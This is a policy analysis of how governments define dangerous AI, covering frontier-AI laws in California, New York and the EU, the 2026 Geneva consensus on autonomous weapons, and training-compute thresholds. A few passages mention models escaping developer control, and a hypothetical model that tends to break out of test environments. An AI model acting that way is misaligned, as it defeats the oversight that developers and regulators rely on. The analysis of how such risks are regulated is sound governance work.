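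The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves even more to the companies. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, it uses "super intelligence" to refer broadly to AI, so the term in its title does not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The companies put their own controls in place and then have them reviewed, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026).

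The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December 2026, after a meeting with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

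The auditors may also have little to audit against at first, since the companies can hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that monitor models around "critical areas" and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". What counts as unexpected depends on the company's expectations, so a company that knows its model tends to break out of test environments could argue that another break-out was expected. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own standard, and perhaps call the standard weak, but the accord gives the auditor no common definition to apply.

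The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 relies more on governments. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, focused on loss of control and "dangerous misuse", including in cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Signatories promise to obey safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and they want early warning of "serious harm". The text defines neither dangerous misuse nor serious harm, so each country's authorities would have to define these terms, much as they had to define terrorism under resolution 1373. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that there are no shared risk limits.

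The Paris text recognises the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, which could in time lead to a shared definition. But the governments that matter most, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

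### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and the EU

Legislation has been more specific than these pledges. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, and requires the largest of them to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident.

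Besides the size of the harm, the definition requires that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could easily find without such a model.

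New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition, "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in 2026 they replaced most of the text with wording based on California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's threshold of 50 people and its list of things a model might do.

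The EU's AI Act has no such number. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. A July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The Act uses the term "serious incident" for events that have already happened, including any malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

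Suppose criminals shut down a regional power grid in winter. Sixty people die, and the damage comes to $400 million. The attackers used a general-purpose model to find weak points and write some of their code, but they chose the target themselves and approved every step. Assume all three laws apply to the model's developer.

In California, the 60 deaths are enough regardless of the damage, because the law requires only one or the other. But the incident still falls outside the definition because the attackers used no CBRN weapon, the model did not escape anyone's control, and people supervised the cyber attack throughout. New York's law gives the same result. The original RAISE Act would also have excluded the incident, even if serious injuries among survivors had brought the total to 100, because that version required the model to act without meaningful human intervention.

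In the EU the developer would probably have to report the attack, because one death is enough for a serious incident and an indirect contribution counts. Under the code, it would have ten days from learning of its model's involvement to report the deaths, or two days if the damage to the grid was irreversible. The developer should also have assessed the danger in advance, because the code covers models that enable people to carry out large cyber attacks. Lawyers could still argue over causation, since the criminals might have found the weak points without the model.

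The American results depend on the method the criminals used. If they had instead killed the same 60 people with a nerve agent, and the model had given them expert-level help in making it, all three laws would cover the incident.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | Same as California | One death is enough for a serious incident |
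| People attack a grid with a model's help | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Probably a serious incident |
| People use a nerve agent with a model's expert help | Within the definition | Within the definition | Serious incident |
| Usual time to report a covered incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The American laws treat the two attacks differently because software that finds security flaws has many legitimate uses, and a developer can't easily tell a defender from an attacker. Few people have a legitimate need for expert help with a nerve agent. But the requirement that a model act alone could become hard to apply as criminals hand more of the work to AI agents. If one of the attackers had clicked "approve" a hundred times without reading anything, a court would have to decide whether that was meaningful oversight. The law's coverage of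 the incident would depend on that decision, even though the harm would be the same either way.

The EU's wider coverage may also burden regulators with many cases in which a model played only a minor part, because companies must report every death to which their models indirectly contributed. The code leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the companies. Each signatory writes its own risk tiers and criteria, which EU officials can then question. European law requires companies to consider a wider range of dangers than American law does, but it sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

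### Whether practice could settle the AI definitions

New York's amendment is the best evidence for convergence so far. Two legislatures began with different definitions, and within a year one had largely adopted the other's. Terrorism laws rarely converged like that. The AI laws probably did so partly because the same companies have to obey both and would rather run one compliance system than two. A developer that sells in Europe must also prepare for the EU's rules, and may find it simplest to record every incident in a form that satisfies all three sets of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call, so they could carry working definitions from one group to the other.

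The lists of dangers already overlap. CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control appear in both American laws, in the EU's code and in the Paris Call. No government is demanding that loss of control be exempted when the cause is just, so in this respect dangerous AI capabilities look easier to define than terrorism.

But the overlap would not decide the power grid case, which depends on how much harm is enough and how much the model must do by itself. Companies have a reason to prefer California's answer because it covers fewer incidents. Without outside pressure, a definition that emerges from practice will probably be close to the narrowest one regulators accept. A federal law, which the accord leaves room for, could also replace the state definitions before other countries copy them.

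The FATF could put economic pressure on countries that adopted a bad definition, which AI regulators cannot do. Countries changed their laws because foreign banks might otherwise avoid doing business with them. Governments could apply similar pressure over AI, for instance by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that fail an inspection, but they would first need a body whose assessments they trusted. The FATF could start with the G7 because those countries dominated world finance. A group that included both the United States and China would have comparable influence over AI, but neither country has signed the Paris Call. A group without China could still set rules for most of the leading companies, though the best open-weight models are Chinese and anyone can download them.

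Even if laws converged, they would probably leave out governments' own use of AI. California excludes lawful federal activity, just as the FATF's definition leaves acts of war unsettled. The most achievable step may be a common way of classifying incidents, which the Paris signatories have discussed. If every company had to record deaths, damage and the model's role in the same way, regulators could at least compare cases, even if one law required a report and another did not.

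## Autonomous weapons: a shared definition without a treaty

On 4 September 2026, governments in a UN group in Geneva adopted by consensus a description of one dangerous use of AI, lethal autonomous weapon systems. These are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. The description does not exempt the governments' own armed forces. Eleven weeks later, the same governments could not agree to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. This is the closest test so far of whether describing a system by its abilities avoids the kind of dispute that has held up the terrorism convention.

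### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 with 128 parties. Governments add protocols to it, and each of the five so far deals with one subject, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore be another sectoral treaty. The parties follow the consensus rule, so any one of them can block a text. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, they have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (They did add a protocol in 2003, but it concerns clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

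Governments put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda in 2013 and held a first meeting of experts in 2014. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties endorsed guiding principles in 2019, and that in 2023 the group concluded that anyone characterising these weapons had to consider how the technology might develop. That conclusion favoured a description based on abilities, since a list of existing drones and missiles would soon have become outdated.

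Late in 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Delegates could therefore draft treaty-like paragraphs without conceding that they would become a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as talks went on. He later told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

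The description of the weapons remained unsettled almost to the end. A list of documents from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) includes the chair's new suggestions on paragraph 25, which contains the description. They are dated 31 August, the first day of the final session. Three days later he asked delegates to leave the paragraph alone because "we are still doing some thinking on that".

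### The December draft and paragraph 25

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what delegates had provisionally accepted nine months before the final text. Aurel Sari quotes the main sentence of the adopted paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The table also draws on statements the chair and Türkiye made on the last day.

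| | Draft of December 2025 | Paragraph 25, adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the weapon and its other components | "functionally integrated combination" | "combination" of parts "operating together" |
| Ability | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Loss of life | Mentioned only in a sub-paragraph, which keeps systems in even if they can be used without killing | Part of the main sentence: "in a way that results in loss of life" |
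| Missing human role | No intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| People's choice of targets | Setting the parameters of a target does not exclude a system | Setting a category of targets does not exclude a system, but choosing a "specific group of targets" apparently does |
| Later changes | States may modify the description or exclude certain types of system | The description does not prejudice future understandings |

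The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may matter most. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, and the older wording excluded the station. In den Bosch said the new phrase meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. These parts operate together, but the combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon.

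The reference to loss of life could have created a large loophole, because an army might say that its system only destroys equipment. The chair tried to close it by explaining that delegates should read the main sentence together with a sub-paragraph about the system's effects. On his reading, a system that can kill in this way fits the description whenever anyone uses it, presumably even on a mission in which nobody dies.

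### What "capable of" covers

Before the group adopted paragraph 25, In den Bosch stated for the record the understanding on which delegates had worked. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told them that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. The designers' intentions and the system's main function did not determine whether the description covered it. The group had discussed but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function. He then asked for comments, and no delegation in the transcript disputed his account.

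For example, a warship's automatic gun may be built to stop incoming missiles, which carry no crew, so under either of the rejected approaches its owner could have argued that it was not a lethal autonomous weapon. But if the gun can also select and shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself, paragraph 25 appears to cover it. A description based on purpose would also have made it easy for governments to exempt their weapons, because the government that orders a weapon can say what it is for. An AI developer could exempt its own model in the same way.

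The chair's explanation of how people choose targets is harder to reconcile with this approach. If a crew orders a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone itself identifies the tanks and selects which to hit, so the description covers it. If the crew instead identifies a particular column of four tanks and sends the same drone to destroy them, the crew has chosen a "specific group of targets". The chair contrasted this with choosing a category, which implies that the description does not cover the drone in this case. Either a system's status depends partly on how its crew uses it, or the drone is covered in both cases because it could have searched the valley by itself. A defence ministry that wanted to keep its drones outside a future treaty would have an obvious reason to argue that a system's status depends on its use.

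Even so, delegates avoided the questions that have divided them over terrorism. Deciding whether the drone is an autonomous weapon does not require knowing whether its owner is a government or a rebel movement, or whether the owner's cause is just. Calling a weapon autonomous also implies no blame. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. A government that holds this view can accept that it owns some.

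### The terms on which states agreed

The agreement committed governments to little, and several of them told the group so. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records Portugal's delegate reminding colleagues that "we are not negotiating a treaty", which left "added room for flexibility". France's delegate also noted that the group had no mandate to negotiate one, and said later work could refine the text. Switzerland and Austria, which wanted something stronger, called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward.

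Türkiye was more explicit about what it was accepting. In a statement on the last day, its delegate said it could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations and did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. Türkiye took the word "must" in the report to refer only to duties a state already had. This matters because the report calls for legal reviews of new weapons, which the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties. Türkiye has not joined that protocol, and it said its consent did not mean it recognised such duties as customary law either. It did not want its acceptance of the text to be treated as evidence of a binding rule, as the Lebanon tribunal had treated 37 national terrorism laws.

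On paragraph 25, Türkiye said that the description left future understandings open and that references to human control did not require "constant direct human control" at every stage. It said the report should not stop weapons from navigating or protecting themselves within limits a person had approved. It also repeated that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Türkiye could therefore accept the description while opposing its use in a binding instrument, which was the main use many other governments wanted to make of it.

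Delegates found it harder to agree on states' duties than on how to describe the weapons. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, had dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. He could find no acceptable verb, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report.

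Negotiators made more cuts in the last hours of the talks. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. Over about 15 hours, American and Russian representatives proposed many changes and succeeded in removing requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, as well as a provision on taking ethical considerations into account. Each of the two delegations reportedly had about ten lawyers, almost twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The text also lost a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) lists among the key safeguards proposed.

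Governments that wanted binding rules still had reason to accept what remained of the report, because it was the first text that every party accepted and that they could start negotiating from. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The Dutch government called it a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

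Sari is more sceptical. He asks in the title of his commentary whether this was "consensus without agreement", and he calls the description a mixed success because it leaves open key questions that will probably return in any future negotiations. His main concern is its breadth. If a radar counts as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack, a state might have to review the radar's legality as though it were a weapon. He does not think this is necessarily wrong, but it is unclear whether delegates intended it.

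Türkiye's statement shows why such a broad description caused few difficulties in September. A state that accepts the text only as a technical reference has no immediate reason to care whether the description covers its radars. It would care a good deal if a treaty required it to review every radar before use, or to let other governments ask how it had done so.

### The November review conference

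Governments disagreed from the start about what to do with the report. At the preparatory meeting, held within days of the report's adoption, Austria's delegate argued that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle anything and that the agreed elements should become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and said states should decide for themselves how people controlled their weapons. The group had recommended only that the review conference endorse the elements without prejudice to future discussions and decide by consensus on the group's future work.

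Many states supported a treaty. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. By the middle of the November conference, it had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against. These counts measure different things and come from a campaign that wants a treaty, but even the 66 parties ready in August were slightly more than half of the CCW's membership.

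The talks required consensus, so a majority could not decide the outcome. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the opening day that the United States and Russia, both major arms producers, looked set to oppose binding negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that international humanitarian law already covered the weapons and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side and wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year.

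In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes almost hour by hour how the proposed mandate changed during the week. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegations also disagreed over whether the new text should mainly clarify existing law or add to it.

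On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to a binding treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

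The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Its final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. Governments will decide only after drafting it whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision will also require consensus, so the United States or Russia can still prevent the text from becoming binding within the CCW.

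The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called this a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Thöni has a point, since governments now have to produce a text, whereas Russia had wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. But after more than a decade of talks, this is a very small concession to the 98 states that were open to a binding text.

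### Whether the description would survive in a treaty

The published accounts of the November conference describe no comparable fight over paragraph 25. Governments argued about the verb, the type of instrument and whether it would contain prohibitions. They had a description of what a treaty might cover, but some did not want one. The terrorism talks have nearly the reverse problem, because delegates have been negotiating a binding convention since 2000 but cannot agree on whom it should cover.

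Even rival military powers may be able to agree on a description if it is based on capability. The United States, Russia and China all joined the September consensus, as did Austria and Brazil, which want far stricter rules. They did not have to agree first on whether autonomous weapons were good or bad. Governments negotiating on dangerous AI models could similarly describe a class of systems in neutral terms and argue about duties later. But the Geneva case gives no reason to expect that argument to be easy, because an agreed description does not give a government a reason to restrict a weapon it wants.

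A more pessimistic reading is that governments agreed on the words only because the text was not legally binding. In the terrorism talks, the General Assembly could likewise adopt its 1994 declaration without a vote partly because the declaration created no crime. In the Geneva group, Portugal and France openly urged flexibility because the text was not a treaty, and Türkiye reserved its position on almost everything that might later have legal effect. If delegates had expected to give up weapons based on paragraph 25, countries with automatic missile defences might have held out for the wording about primary function that the group did not adopt.

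This reading explains why governments consented, but not quite why they negotiated as they did. Delegates proposed rival descriptions and asked the chair to explain "specific group of targets", which they probably would not have done if they thought the words would never matter. The United States and Russia also used many lawyers, although most of the changes the press reported concerned human control rather than the description. Governments evidently expected others to quote the text back to them later. The description has therefore passed a real but fairly weak test, since governments with opposed interests examined it closely and could tolerate it while keeping the right to reopen it.

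The next two years should provide a stronger test, because delegates will have to draft without knowing whether the result will bind them. Cautious governments will treat every paragraph as if it might. They may find it easiest to leave the main sentence alone and ask for exclusions, which the December draft expressly allowed for. Missile defences would probably be among the first requests, followed by other weapons that large armies already own. If the list grew long, governments would again be arguing over an exclusion clause, though about types of weapon rather than whose cause was just. If they kept paragraph 25 largely intact and argued only over what to prohibit, the case for capability wording would be much stronger than it is now.

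Dangerous AI capabilities would still be harder to define than these weapons. In most cases, a drone either can or cannot attack a target without its operator, but a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen comes in degrees. Governments would have to agree on how much help is too much and on which evaluations to trust.

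## Thresholds based on computing power

Governments could avoid both problems, at least at first, by counting the computation used to train a model. A rule that applies above 10²⁵ operations doesn't depend on a perpetrator, motive or cause. Developers also know roughly how much computation a training run will need before they start it, whereas nobody can test the model until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute thresholds largely for these reasons, while conceding that they are an indirect proxy for risk. Because computation is not harmful in itself, a threshold is useful only while it tracks the abilities that worry governments.

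### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numerical values that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the usual estimate for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying by the parameter and adding the result takes two, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models engineers count only the active parameters.

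Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but slightly less than half of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Developers can also estimate total computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Under the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip, training the model in the example would take about 12,500 chips running for three months. Few organisations can afford this, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

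Regulators still have to choose what to count and how precisely. If a developer generates 100 private samples of text and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used for all 100, but it excludes experiments that served only to inform the engineers. It accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have crossed the EU threshold. Delegates could argue over such rules for a long time, but the rules don't depend on whose cause is just.

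### What the thresholds trigger

| Training compute | Where | Main duties above it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| 10²⁵ | EU | Notifying the Commission within two weeks, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft | Same as above |
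| 10²⁶ | California | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 10²⁶ | New York | Similar to California, plus registration and a fee for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| 10²⁶ | Illinois | Similar to California, plus yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

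Computing thresholds have different legal effects in Europe and the United States. Under the European Union's *Article 51*, crossing 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and that the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The legal test is therefore capability, and the threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. In the three American states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations does not qualify, however dangerous it may be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators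 had excluded models below the threshold to satisfy opponents of the bill.

Several of these rules changed in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July but kept the 10²⁵ figure. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Illinois joined the other two states when its governor signed a law on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In March, New York stopped requiring that a frontier model also cost more than $100 million in computation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that legislators also removed a clause covering smaller models derived from a frontier model.

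None of these laws bans training a model because of its size, but some proposed treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numerical thresholds. One would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The model in the example would be illegal under the first two and would need a licence or monitoring under the others. The campaigner Andrea Miotti and his co-authors have also raised their own thresholds considerably. In 2023 they proposed regulating models above 10²¹ operations, but they later proposed regulating them above 10²⁵ and banning them above 10²⁷.

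### Two numerical limits in arms control

Governments have used proxies like computing power before. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to an explosive yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Negotiators had roughly a month to settle the details before a summit in Moscow. Seismologists could already detect much smaller explosions, so the limits of verification do not explain the 150-kiloton figure. Critics complained that it was high enough for both countries to keep developing most of the weapons they wanted. The limit also took effect only at the end of March 1976, and the United States tested several larger devices in the meantime.

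The two governments then disagreed about how to measure yields. Each estimated the other's from seismic waves, but the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look too big. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that some Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet record consistent with compliance. That year each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with stricter verification rules. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

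The two states took sixteen years to make a single number binding, although both had said they would respect it in the meantime. Measurement problems caused much of the delay, but scientists could reduce them by comparing instruments. The terrorism negotiators have never had an equivalent way to reduce their disagreement.

The missile export guidelines of 1987 were more closely linked to the danger. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, seven Western governments agreed to refuse by default to export any missile able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They considered 500 kilograms the approximate weight of a crude early nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres the shortest distance that would matter strategically in a compact region such as the Middle East.

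China sold Pakistan parts for the M-11 missile and maintained that the missile fell outside the guidelines. It advertised the M-11 with a heavier payload and a range just under 300 kilometres. The United States replied that the missile would fly further with a lighter load, and imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993. In October 1994 China accepted that the limit applied to a missile's "inherent capability" rather than to its advertised range. The chair of the autonomous weapons talks used much the same idea to explain the words "is capable of".

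The 500-kilogram figure also became outdated as governments began to worry about chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than a nuclear warhead. In 1993 the members extended the presumption to missiles of any size if the exporter believed the buyer meant to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Exporters therefore had to judge buyers' intentions after all, at least for missiles below the numerical limits.

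### Why the number loses its meaning

Unlike a limit on the explosive yield of nuclear tests, a fixed limit on training computation permits more capable models each year, because developers learn to use computation more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations about 18 months later without crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

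In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built it on a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training that base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The later training that turned it into R1 probably did not add enough to reach the threshold. Gupta and Reddie point out that DeepSeek also used chips that complied with American export controls.

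Developers can make a small model capable by training it on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Suppose a developer has the 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of private text and trains a model with 20 billion active parameters on it. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing the text takes another 8 × 10²⁴, because the large model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. The Commission's rules count both, and the total of 9.2 × 10²⁴ is just under the threshold. They do not count the 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large model, although the small one could not have been distilled without it. If the developer published the text, even the 8 × 10²⁴ would not count, since nobody could reliably tell that text from other public data. The Commission could still designate the small model as a systemic risk, but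 officials would first have to notice it. New York's original law would have automatically covered distilled copies of any frontier model.

Developers and users can also improve results after training by letting a model work for longer, try many approaches or divide a task among several copies. If the large model in the example spent 100 million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software, it would perform about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is roughly 1/600,000 of the operations used to train it, too few to matter for any plausible training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute regime attaches its duties to training rather than use. A government could limit the size of the data centres that run models, but ordinary businesses use the same data centres, and a dangerous search might need only a small part of one.

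According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds are useful only if dangerous models require large, monitored groups of chips and models below the threshold are safe. The efficiency gains undermine the second condition, and developers could undermine the first by splitting a training run among many sites too small to attract inspectors. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored sites, lowering their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for telltale data transfers. Each would make inspection more intrusive or more difficult.

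Authorities mostly rely on developers to report truthfully how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical means of checking these reports. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest comparing estimates based on hardware with those based on model size, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large data centres. A treaty would probably need all of these measures, because a training run gives off no signal comparable to the seismic waves that let the United States detect Soviet nuclear explosions from another continent.

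### Small weapons and the first filter

In January 2026 Gupta and Reddie argued that compute had become a substitute for the danger it was supposed to measure. The small targeting models in their example, described earlier, would fall below every threshold in the table. They also think that rules about infrastructure give the companies that own it too much influence over the debate. Without a definition of the harm, they argue, governments can renegotiate the threshold whenever commercial priorities change. As examples, they cite the export rules withdrawn in 2025 and the Trump administration's decision that December to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

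Defenders of thresholds do not dispute that the measure is crude. Scholefield and colleagues adopt Heim and Koessler's description of training compute as an "initial filter", which identifies models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* likewise calls it a useful "pre-screen" that cannot govern what happens afterwards. On this view, it matters little if the threshold catches some harmless models, because testing will clear them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a high threshold burdens only a few companies, which do training runs that large once or twice a year.

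That last point partly answers the complaint about incumbents, since small companies below the threshold avoid the paperwork and the largest ones pay for it. But Gupta and Reddie are mainly concerned with influence, and a regulator that deals with only five or six companies may well depend on them for advice about where to set the threshold.

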